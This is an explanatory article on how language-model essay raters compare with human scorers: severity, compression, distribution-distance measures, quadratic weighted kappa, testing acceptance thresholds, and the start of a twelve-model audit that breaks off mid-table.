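# Matching human score distributions with language-model raters: prompting, score correction and fine-tuning

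## Raters, rubrics and score distributions

A language-model rater is a language model that scores work such as student essays, short exam answers, peer reviews, clinical drawings, or the outputs of other language models. People use these raters because human scoring is slow and expensive. AI evaluation researchers call them "LLM judges", while the older literature on educational testing uses the term "automated scoring". A model's scores often rank items roughly as people would, but are lower or higher than human scores, or bunch in one part of the scale. A 4 from the model then does not mean the same as a 4 from a trained person, and treating the two as equal leads to systematic errors.

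### Rubrics and scales

A rubric is the written framework for judging a response. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) applies the term to scoring criteria, scoring guides and rating scales with descriptors. With some rubrics, raters give one holistic score for the whole response, and with others they give analytic scores for separate aspects. The essay section of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, uses an analytic rubric. Raters score five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total between 0 and 1,000.

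Scores of this kind form an ordered scale. A 4 is better than a 3, but the difference in quality between a 2 and a 3 may not equal the difference between a 3 and a 4. When people average the scores, they treat these differences as equal, mostly for convenience.

A rubric leaves a lot open to interpretation, such as how much development counts as "some development", so human scorers also learn from examples. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes how scorers are trained for one state test. Scorers answer the question themselves, review the rubric and some benchmark responses, score a training pack, discuss it, and then score a qualifying pack. They get two attempts, and those who cannot score accurately and consistently do not score that question. Scorers therefore learn part of the scale from the examples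 and discussion rather than from the rubric's text.

### How a model returns a score

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A prompted rater is a language model that receives the rubric, the item and an instruction to return a score, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). It is zero-shot if the prompt contains no scored examples and few-shot if it contains some.

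A language model's score can be read from its written answer or calculated from its token probabilities. Reading the written answer is the simplest method. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with twelve models, choosing each token partly at random, so the same essay could get different scores on repeated calls. The other method uses the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the allowed scores, rescaled to sum to one. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language essays, also averages the levels from 0 to 9, weighting each by its probability. If levels 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 4.1, whereas taking the most likely level would give 4.

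A model's score can be the probability-weighted average of the score levels or the single most likely level. This choice affects the score distribution, the share of items that receive each score. A weighted average can reach the top score of 9 only if the model puts all its probability on 9, so averaging tends to pull scores toward the middle. Taking the most likely level can still give the lowest and highest scores, but it produces more ties.

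A fine-tuned rater is a model whose weights have been updated by further training on items that people scored. In a typical example, *When Rubrics Change* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on critical-thinking essays. The model receives an essay and the full rubric, and learns to produce a short justification followed by the rubric label. A different language model wrote the justifications beforehand to explain why each essay deserved its existing label. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the target text a low probability, so training raises the probability of the human label.

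Researchers can also correct a model's scores without changing its weights. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fits such a correction on a set of human-scored items, because an unmodified model may be systematically stricter or more lenient than human raters. Researchers call a small set of such items an anchor set.

### Order, level and spread

A rater's score is compared with a human reference score, which may come from one person, an average of several people's scores, or an expert who settled a disagreement. A rater's scores can differ from the reference scores in how they order the items, in their average, or in their spread, and a rater that gets one of these right may still get the others wrong.

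Rank agreement is the degree to which two raters put items in the same order, regardless of the numbers they use. Severity is a tendency to score below the reference on average, and leniency is a tendency to score above it. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) explain in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* that a severe rater underestimates test-takers' ability and a lenient one overestimates it. They also describe raters who stay in the middle of the scale regardless of the test-taker's ability, which most harms people whose true scores lie near the ends. This is one form of compression, the use of a narrower part of the scale than human raters use. Weak items then score too high and strong ones too low.

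Take five essays on a 100-point scale, with a pass mark of 60 and a distinction mark of 75. The numbers are invented.

| Essay | Human reference | Severe model | Compressed model | Scrambled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| B | 66 | 46 | 68 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| D | 74 | 54 | 72 | 66 |
| E | 78 | 58 | 74 | 70 |
| Mean | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

The severe model orders the essays perfectly, and its scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human scores. But it fails all five writers, all of whom the human raters passed. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A gap of 20 points in 100 is realistic, since the most severe model in Sunkavalli's study averaged 189 points below the reference on the 1,000-point ENEM scale.

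The compressed model ranks the essays correctly and gives the right mean, and nobody fails. But essay E loses its distinction, and the scores make the writers look more alike than they are. Average error is a poor way to detect this problem. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) note in *Quantiles, Not Points* that a method can keep its average error low by pulling every prediction towards the mean, yet still fail to match the shape of the human distribution.

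The scrambled model gives the same five scores as the human raters, so its mean and spread also match, but it gives its one distinction to essay C and puts essay E in the middle. A report that a model matches the human score distribution is not evidence that it agrees with people about each item, or vice versa.

The faults also differ in how easily they can be repaired. Adding 20 points corrects the severe model, and stretching the scores around their mean corrects the compressed one. Neither helps the scrambled model because, as Subasic and colleagues point out, a correction that never maps a higher score below a lower one cannot reorder items. Compression is harder to repair on a five-point scale, where a compressed model has to give many items the same score. Those ties lose ranking information, and stretching cannot restore it. Scores can bunch in the middle of the scale or near the top.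 *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoid the extremes, while *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes ratings of single responses that crowd near the top and often tie.

A "severe" rater is one that gives low scores, whatever the scale measures. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places models on a human-calibrated scale for hateful comments, where a higher score means more hateful. A severe rater on that scale flags fewer comments as hateful, which most people would call lenient.

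### Two meanings of calibration

Score calibration means making a model's scores mean the same as human scores on the same scale. In practice, this usually involves matching the distribution of scores over many items. If people give 10% of essays the top score, the model should too, and to about the same essays, which requires it to rank essays in roughly the same order as people do.

Other researchers use "calibration" to mean predicting an item's label distribution, which is the spread of scores that several people give to that item. Suppose ten people rate two essays from 1 to 5. All ten give the first essay a 3, while the second gets five 1s and five 5s. Both averages are 3, so a model that returns 3 for both matches the average ratings perfectly but doesn't show that raters disagreed about the second essay. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, define the label distribution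 as the share of annotators who chose each rating, and compare it with the probabilities that the model assigns to the same ratings.

A model that predicted every item's label distribution correctly would also reproduce the overall distribution of individual human ratings when its predictions were pooled. The converse is not true, because a model could return that overall distribution for every essay and match it exactly when pooled, yet its predictions would carry no information about any single essay.

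The difference in aims reflects different views of why human raters disagree. One tradition treats each label as a noisy reading of a hidden true label and tries to recover the true one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) holds that variation among human labels need not be noise, and makes the observed distribution its target. Evidence from some tasks supports taking this variation seriously. Lyu and colleagues cite a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When 100 annotators labelled each item, the majority label differed from the original majority label for 25% of the items in one selected subset and 32% in another. For an exam with a detailed rubric and trained scorers, treating disagreement as error seems more reasonable, though probably never entirely right.

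From here on, score calibration has the meaning that concerns many items. Label distributions return where training aims at them, as in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which fine-tunes a model so that its probabilities for an item approach the human split. (Testing companies have a further use for the word: a "calibration test" can be the qualifying test that a human scorer must pass.)

### The human yardstick

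If disagreement between raters is at least partly error, the human reference score also contains error. Test theory treats that score as the sum of measurement error and a true score, which is the average over an unlimited number of independent administrations of the test. A model that matched one rater's scores perfectly would also reproduce that rater's mistakes. Model performance is therefore usually compared with the agreement between two trained people who scored the same items independently.

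The correlation between machine and human scores depends heavily on the quality of the human scores. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, then added human raters of varying reliability. The same machine scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly with each other, and at 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well.

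An automated scorer can agree with human raters more than they agree with one another. In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, a nearly perfect system correlated at 0.80 with individual raters, who correlated at only 0.65 with one another. Two human scores each contain error, whereas nearly all the error in the system–human comparison came from the human score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics, on the grounds that a model cannot reasonably agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. That is fine as a rule of thumb, but it is not a mathematical limit, and a model that exceeds the human–human figure may only be less noisy than a single person.

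Rater error also distorts the distribution the model is supposed to match. In a simulation, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.74 points for the true scores, 0.83 for scores from fairly reliable raters and 1.14 for scores from unreliable raters. Even if a model's scores matched the true scores exactly, they would look compressed next to the unreliable raters' scores. Averaging several raters' scores narrows the spread again, so anyone who wants to match "the human distribution" has to decide which raters' scores to use and whether to average them.

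Analysts can make a related mistake when they sort essays by human score and find that the model marks down the best ones. Some essays reached the top group partly because a rater was generous that day, and a second human would mark them down too. Sunkavalli warns that this effect, regression to the mean, is enough to make the model's scores look compressed, and guards against it by sorting essays on one rater's scores and comparing the model's scores with another rater's.

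Even where the agreement figures are equal, a model is not interchangeable with a second human. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a manual from the testing organization ETS, explains that if a program assigns raters to responses at random, differences between two people reflect individual quirks and can line up with the characteristics of test-takers only by chance. Differences between a model and a person reflect the same kind of quirks but may also have a systematic component. The human benchmark should cover average scores as well as how raters rank the responses. On the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli used, the average scores of the two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range or less. Comparing human raters with each other cannot reveal an error they all share.

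### When the mismatch matters

Cutoffs are the clearest case, as the five essays show, but averages are affected too. If a model is severe, a school's mean score is too low by the same amount, and scoring more essays does not help because the errors are all in the same direction. Comparisons over time go wrong when the model changes between two rounds of scoring, because students appear to improve or decline when only the rater has changed. Sunkavalli found shifts of up to 133 points in 1,000 between successive versions of a model. McCaffrey and colleagues set the strictest requirement for scores that replace human ratings while everything that depends on them, such as the conversion tables, stays the same. Those scores might need a mean and variance similar to those of the human ratings, or even the same distribution.

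When scores serve as rewards in GRPO, a common method for training language models, the model produces a group of responses to each query and learns from how their rewards compare. Severity that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't affect this comparison, but ties can remove the differences the model learns from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts the groups in which every response gets the same reward, because those groups provide no learning signal. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a model's score with a test of whether the answer works, a score that is constant within a group adds nothing to the ranking.

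The mismatch matters least for ranking. If one rater scores every item, severity doesn't change the order, and compression changes it only by producing ties. Severity may also have little effect on which model is chosen. When Sunkavalli subtracted each model's severity and ranked the models again by agreement with human scores, no change in rank was larger than chance could produce, although the test could have detected only large reversals. Severity can change the order of items when different raters score different items. If a severe model scores half of the applicants and a lenient one scores the other half, an applicant's rank depends partly on which model read the application.

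## How to measure the gap between model and human scores

A model can score too severely, use too narrow a range and rank items poorly at the same time, and different statistics measure different errors. The invented example below has 100 items scored from 1 to 5. Each row covers the items that humans gave a particular score, and the middle columns show how many of those items the model gave each score.

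| Human score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Items | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3.30 |
| All | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 2.50 |

The human mean is 3.0 and the model's is 2.5, so the model is severe by half a point. It is also compressed, since 90 of its scores are 2s or 3s and it never gives a 5. The last column shows the two faults together. Items that people scored 1 average 1.6 from the model, which is too high, while items that people scored 5 average only 3.3. (Error in the human scores can produce a milder version of this pattern by itself, through regression to the mean.)

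The simplest statistic is exact agreement. The model matches the human score on 41 of the 100 items, which lie on the table's diagonal. It comes within one point on 89 items and scores the other 11 two points too low. A rater that gave every item a 3 would match the human score on 40% of items and come within one point on 80%, so these percentages mean little unless the reader knows how the human scores are spread.

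Most of the other measures need only a few more numbers. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which is 1.20 for the human scores and 0.45 for the model's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1.10 for the human scores and 0.67 for the model's. The covariance is the average over items of the human score's difference from the human mean times the model score's difference from the model's mean. It is 0.49, and it is positive because the items that people liked also tend to get higher scores from the model. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, is 0.65.

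### Histograms and density curves

Few displays work better than a histogram for a five-point scale. The human bars have heights of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10, and the model's are 5, 45, 45, 5 and 0. Placing them side by side makes it easy to see that the model's scores are lower (severity) and less spread out (compression).

Many papers plot density curves instead. A density curve, or kernel density estimate (KDE), is a smoothed histogram. The plotting software places a small bump over every score and adds the bumps together:

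f(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

In this formula, n is the number of scores, xᵢ is the i-th score, and K is the shape of each bump, usually a bell curve. The bandwidth, h, sets the width of the bumps, so a larger h gives a smoother curve.

Kernel density estimation works well for scores that can take almost any value, such as averages weighted by token probabilities, but it can mislead with whole-number scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a bell curve centred on 5 has half its area above 5, so the plot shows scores that nobody could have given. Many programs choose the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation by n to the power −1/5, where n is the number of scores. For the 100 human scores, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.44, which puts about 10% of the area under the human curve below 1 or above 5. Cutting off the plot at 1 and 5 hides that area without adding it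 back inside the scale.

Scott's rule also gives each rater a different bandwidth, which is a less obvious problem. The model's scores have a smaller standard deviation, so their bandwidth is only 0.27. The human curve has one smooth peak with a height of 0.39, while the model's curve has two sharp peaks with heights of 0.67 and a deep dip between them at a score of 2.5. This makes the model's scores look far more concentrated than the human scores and split into two separate groups, yet the tallest histogram bars are similar, at 45 for the model and 40 for the humans. With a bandwidth of 0.44 for both, the peak heights are 0.45 for the model and 0.39 for the humans, and the dip almost disappears.

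So the default setting exaggerates the fault that the plot is meant to reveal. Anyone who plots density curves for whole-number scores should at least use the same bandwidth for both raters and state it. Bars are safer, but neither kind of plot replaces a statistic that others can compare.

### Three measures of distance between distributions

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the model's mean minus the human mean, divided by a standard deviation so that people can compare tasks with different scales. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions in use. One divides by the standard deviation of the human ratings, which gives −0.46 in the worked example. The other divides by a pooled standard deviation, here the square root of the average of the two variances, and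 gives −0.55. Compression in the model's scores shrinks the pooled standard deviation, so the same half-point of severity gives an SMD further from zero. Anyone reporting an SMD therefore needs to state which version they used. Neither version measures spread, so a rater with the right mean has an SMD of zero even if its scores are badly compressed.

The Wasserstein distance covers the whole distribution and is the average number of scale points the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The easiest way to calculate it is to compare how many items pass at every possible cutoff.

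| Cutoff | Items at or above it, human | Items at or above it, model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The gaps add up to 60, and dividing by 100 items gives a distance of 0.60 points. Each gap is also the error in the pass rate at one cutoff. For example, if the pass mark is 4, people pass 30 items and the model passes 5.

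The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means. In the example it is larger, 0.60 against 0.50, because the model is too lenient at the lowest cutoff and too strict at the others. Adding half a point to every model score makes the means equal but leaves the distance at 0.60, and no other constant lowers it. If both sets of scores are sorted from lowest to highest and paired off, the model's score is below the human score in 50 pairs and equal or above in the other 50. Raising every model score by up to a point therefore widens the gaps in the second group by as much as it narrows them in the first.

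For each score, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's share to the second's. It then averages these logarithms, using the first distribution's shares as weights. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out that it is asymmetric and can be undefined where the distributions don't overlap. Both drawbacks appear in the example. With the human distribution first, the divergence is infinite, because people gave ten 5s and the model gave none. With the model's first, it is 0.31. Analysts often avoid the infinity by giving empty scores a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share they choose, rising by about 0.23 with every tenfold cut.

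The other drawback is that KL divergence ignores the order of the scores, which is why Subasic and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a model reproduces the human distribution except that five of the ten 1s become 2s. If they became 4s instead, the mistake would be worse, but the KL divergence would be the same because people gave equally many 2s and 4s. The Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.05 to 0.15.

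For whole sets of ordered scores, then, the Wasserstein distance is the better default. All three measures use only totals, though, so they don't reflect which item got which score. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of human-rated conversations to shift and stretch the scores of several models. This reduced the average Wasserstein distance from the human ratings from 0.69 to 0.41, but it did not change the order of the conversations, and the best model's rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

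### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement on individual items. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968, and Fleiss and Cohen used quadratic weights in 1973, according to *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019). QWK is now the usual statistic in research on essay scoring.

The calculation starts with a matrix of weights, one for every possible pair of scores. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric for Automated Essay Scoring*, give the weight for scores i and j on a scale with K levels as

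w = 1 − ((i − j) / (K − 1))²

On a five-point scale, the weight is 1 for a pair of equal scores, 0.94 for a difference of one point, 0.75 for two, 0.44 for three and 0 for four. In the example, 41 items match, 48 differ by one point and 11 differ by two, so the average weight is 0.9425.

That figure looks high, but random pairing would also do well. People gave a 5 to 10% of the items and the model gave a 2 to 45%, so if someone paired the two sets of scores at random, 4.5 items in 100 would combine a human 5 with a model 2. (The real table has none.) Doing this for every cell gives an average weight of 0.8813 by chance. QWK is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the rater achieves:

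QWK = (0.9425 − 0.8813) / (1 − 0.8813) = 0.52

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Negative values are possible too.

A simpler formula is hidden in this one. Each weight is 1 minus a squared difference divided by 16, and the 16s cancel. That leaves

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference, real pairs) / (mean squared difference, random pairs)

For the real pairs, the 48 one-point errors add 48 to the sum of squared differences and the 11 two-point errors add 44, so the mean squared difference is 0.92. The two-point errors account for almost half of that sum.

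For any two sets of paired scores, the mean squared difference also equals

variance of model + variance of human − 2 × covariance + (difference in means)²

Random pairing leaves the means and variances as they are, but on average it reduces the covariance to zero. The random figure is therefore 0.45 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 1.90, and the real one is 1.90 − 0.98 = 0.92. Putting both into the previous formula gives

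QWK = 2 × covariance / (variance of model + variance of human + (difference in means)²)

which is 0.98 / 1.90, or 0.52 again.

This is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, proposed in 1989 as a measure of agreement for continuous measurements. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calls the formula an approximation to QWK and found an average error of 0.005 in simulations. However, the algebra above is exact as long as the variances and the covariance are all computed by dividing by the number of items. Many programs divide by one less than that by default.

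### What severity and compression do to QWK

Lin's coefficient is a product of two parts. One is the correlation. The other is a factor that equals 1 when the two raters have the same mean and standard deviation, and is smaller otherwise. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) writes it as

factor = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v is the ratio of the standard deviations and u is the difference in means divided by the square root of their product. So v measures compression and u measures severity. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026) describes the correlation as precision and the factor as accuracy, and notes that high concordance requires both.

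In the example, v is 0.61 and u² is 0.34, so the factor is 0.77. Multiplying this factor by the correlation of 0.67 gives 0.52. The next table shows the effect of correcting each of the two faults separately, with fractional scores allowed.

| Change to the model's scores | Correlation | QWK | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Add half a point | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
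| Stretch to the human standard deviation, keep the model's mean | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Do both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Severity and compression lower QWK by about the same amount here. After both are corrected, QWK equals the correlation, and no further shifting or stretching can raise it. The remaining gap to 1 comes from items that the model misplaces relative to others. More flexible corrections, such as quantile mapping, can also match the shape of the human distribution, but they don't remove most of this error.

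The last column shows that two reasonable goals conflict. Once the mean is right, stretching the scores raises QWK from 0.59 to 0.67, but it also raises the mean squared difference from 0.67 to 0.80. When a model is unsure which essays are excellent, moderate scores are the safest guess, so a rater that minimizes squared error should produce compressed scores. Casabianca and colleagues likewise note that matching the human mean and standard deviation maximizes QWK but is not necessarily the best scale for predicting true scores. Someone who wants a small error on each item will therefore choose a different correction for the same model than someone who wants to match the human distribution.

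Moderate severity and compression also lower QWK only a little. If the spread is right but the model is severe by 0.15 human standard deviations, the factor is 0.99, and at half a standard deviation it is still 0.89. Compression to 80% of the human spread gives a factor of 0.98, and compression to half gives 0.80. A rater that ranks essays very well can therefore use half the human spread and still have a respectable QWK.

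Three different faults affect QWK, so you can't tell from QWK alone which of them is present. The raters below all have a QWK of 0.52 against human scores with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.10. They are idealized, so they give fractional scores, and the severe one gives some scores below 1.

| Rater | Correlation | Mean | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
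| Worked example | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Severe only | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Compressed only | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Noisy only | 0.52 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

As in the earlier example with five essays, shifting or stretching the scores would correct the severe and compressed raters but not the noisy one. Someone who saw only the QWK could not tell whether to correct the scores or replace the model.

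Randomly shuffling the 100 human scores among the items gives an extreme version of the noisy rater. The shuffled scores have exactly the human distribution, so the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence and the SMD are all zero. The covariance and the QWK are zero on average, although the QWK for a single shuffle of 100 items can easily be 0.1 above or below zero. Even so, the shuffled scores match the originals exactly on about 26% of items and are within one point on about 66%.

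### How QWK depends on the sample and the scale

QWK also changes with the items in the sample, even if the rater stays the same. In the worked example, removing the 20 items that people scored 1 or 5 raises exact agreement from 41% to 46% but lowers QWK from 0.52 to 0.35. The remaining items are more alike, so randomly paired scores agree more closely and the model has less room to improve on chance. The same model would get a higher QWK in a school with a wide range of ability than in a selective one. Comparisons of QWK across datasets are therefore unreliable, even when the rubric is the same.

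QWK also depends on the range of scores. Doewes and colleagues give an example with three essays. One rater gives 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives 2, 1 and 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to just under 0.79, although they agree and disagree on the same essays as before. The example is very small, but it shows how a few extreme items on which everyone agrees can raise QWK.

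The same researchers trained essay scorers on ASAP, a public dataset of student essays with scores from two human raters, and varied how they combined the two scores. On one essay question, a simple ridge regression model had a QWK of 0.66 when trained to predict the mean of the two scores and 0.74 when trained to predict their sum. Doubling every score can't change QWK, so the difference probably comes from rounding the means to whole numbers. With a stronger model on the same question, using the sum instead of the mean raised QWK from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, from 0.53 to 0.35.

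The verbal labels for kappa values add to the confusion, because the same scores can get different labels depending on how disagreements are weighted. On a common scale, values up to 0.20 mean slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, and 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. For the 100 pairs of scores in the worked example, ordinary kappa is 0.17 (slight). Weighting each disagreement by its size gives 0.34 (fair), and weighting it by its squared size gives 0.52 (moderate).

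In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) used real and synthetic data to vary dataset size, class imbalance and score range, and found that QWK was sometimes unstable or misleading. They favour variants of Gwet's AC2, another agreement coefficient. AC2 may be a better single number, but any single number will mix severity, compression and poor ranking.

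### Acceptance thresholds in educational testing

Testing organizations have to decide whether a scoring model is good enough to use, and most start from thresholds that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. As Casabianca and colleagues describe them, there are three:

- QWK or correlation between model and human scores of at least 0.70
- QWK between model and human no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters
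- an SMD smaller than 0.15 in either direction

The rationale for 0.70 is that its square is about 0.5, so the model accounts for roughly half the variance in the scores. This reasoning works for a correlation but less well for QWK, because the same QWK can occur with very different correlations.

These thresholds are used on a large scale. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written responses to the state's reading and language tests. For about 72% of them, the final score came only from an automated engine trained on human scores. The contractor flagged a question if the engine's QWK was more than 0.10 below the human–human figure, or if the SMD, with a pooled standard deviation, exceeded 0.15. Another check allowed exact agreement to fall up to 5.25% below the human–human rate. Total essay scores had no comparable human–human figure,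 so they needed a QWK of at least 0.70. All questions met the criteria on a random sample of responses that people also scored. The contractor had first removed blank, off-topic and otherwise unusual responses, which is reasonable for testing how well an engine applies a rubric but leaves out some of the hardest cases.

The worked example fails both fixed thresholds, with a QWK of 0.52 and an SMD of about −0.5, but scores with less obvious faults can pass them.

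QWK alone can miss a difference in severity between model and human scores. Casabianca and colleagues took one writing question, scored from 0 to 2, from an English test for school students. They altered the automated scores in various ways and recalculated everyone's results. Raising the scores by 0.57 standard deviations of the true human scores left QWK at 0.78, above the 0.70 threshold. But on a shortened version of the test, the share of students who landed in the same performance level as under human scoring fell from 99% to 92%. When the researchers instead added random noise until QWK was 0.57, the share was 90%. The two changes did similar damage to students' results, but the QWK threshold would have caught only the noise. The SMD threshold is meant to catch shifts in scores and would have caught this one. On the full-length test, where this question counted for less, the shifted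 scores did almost no harm.

Compression is harder to catch, because none of the three thresholds applies directly to the spread of the scores. A model with the right mean, a correlation of 0.90 with human scores and half the human standard deviation would have an SMD of zero and a QWK of 0.72. If two human raters have a QWK of 0.80 with each other, the model passes every test, yet it would typically give a student at the top of the human scale a score only about halfway between the average and the top. This is a serious gap in the standard checks for language-model raters, and comparing the two standard deviations would close it with almost no extra work.

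A fixed threshold of 0.70 also does not adjust for how consistent the human raters are. Uto uses two human scores per essay to calculate the QWK that two hypothetical models would reach against the average of those scores. One model predicts every true score perfectly, and the other makes random errors as large as a single human rater's. On ASAP, the perfect model would average 0.93 and the human-like one 0.81, while the two human raters have a QWK of 0.75 with each other. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with scores for six separate traits, the corresponding figures are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.50.

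The human-like model would therefore fail the 0.70 rule on ELLIPSE by a wide margin, even though it is as accurate as the trained people it might replace. On one ASAP question, the rules are too easy. A fine-tuned BERT model (an older and smaller kind of language model) passed both rules with a QWK of 0.76, which was 0.09 below the human–human figure, but the human-like model would have reached 0.89. Uto's calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If human raters share a bias, the perfect model could not reach the ceiling Uto gives it.

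Some testing researchers now prefer a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It compares the model's squared error in predicting true human scores with the error from giving every response the average score. Casabianca and colleagues report one question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both excellent, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A similar calculation can be done on the worked example, using observed human scores instead of true ones. Giving every item a 3 produces a mean squared error of 1.20, and the model's is 0.92, a reduction of 23%. Calculating PRMSE requires at least some responses with two human scores, and there is no accepted threshold for it yet.

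### What to report

Published studies often don't report enough to measure the gap. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and recorded QWK for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. For another 22, the reviewers had to use a correlation, which can't show whether a model is more severe or more lenient than human raters. Some studies reported an average over many prompts or models and others only the best result, so the reviewers did not calculate an overall figure.

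The full table of human scores against model scores is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can work out every other statistic from it. The table is small for a five-point scale, but if the scale is too long to print one, the figures below are a reasonable minimum. They should come with the source of the human reference score and, if a second set of human scores exists, the same figures for two human raters on the same items. The interval for QWK matters more than people tend to think, because with 100 items it is about 0.2 wide, which is larger than many of the differences between models that papers treat as findings.

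| Figure | Worked example | Fault it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items at each score, human and model | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 and 5, 45, 45, 5, 0 | Unused scores, wrong pass rates |
| Difference in means, in points | −0.50 | Severity or leniency |
| SMD, with the denominator named | −0.46 (human standard deviation) | Severity, across different scales |
| Standard deviations, human and model | 1.10 and 0.67 | Compression |
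| Wasserstein distance | 0.60 | Any mismatch between the distributions |
| Correlation | 0.67 | Poor ranking |
| QWK, with a 95% interval | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | Poor agreement on individual items |
| Exact agreement, and the rate from always giving the most common human score | 41% and 40% | Agreement that comes from the spread of the scores alone |

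## How far prompted models' scores lie from human scores

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 is the most thorough measurement of this gap so far. Twelve models scored the same essays several times with the same prompt, so differences between two models' average scores come from the models. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, and reported both the predictions that held and those that failed.

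### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

The Portuguese part of the audit used 977 practice essays that students had written for ENEM, the Brazilian exam, and submitted to public correction websites. Evaluators there scored them on the official rubric, but the dataset has only one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify the evaluators. The English part used 1,400 essays from four ASAP sets, and two trained raters had scored each essay independently.

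Six of the models came from Anthropic, three from Amazon, two from Meta and one from Qwen. None came from OpenAI or Google. Each model received one rubric prompt per language and scored every essay three times. It had to answer with scores only, in at most 100 tokens, so it could not reason in writing first. One model became unavailable partway through, so eleven scored the English essays.

| Model | Portuguese: difference from human mean (points of 1,000) | Portuguese: correlation | Portuguese: QWK | English: difference from human mean (% of range, average of four sets) |
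|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −17.2 |
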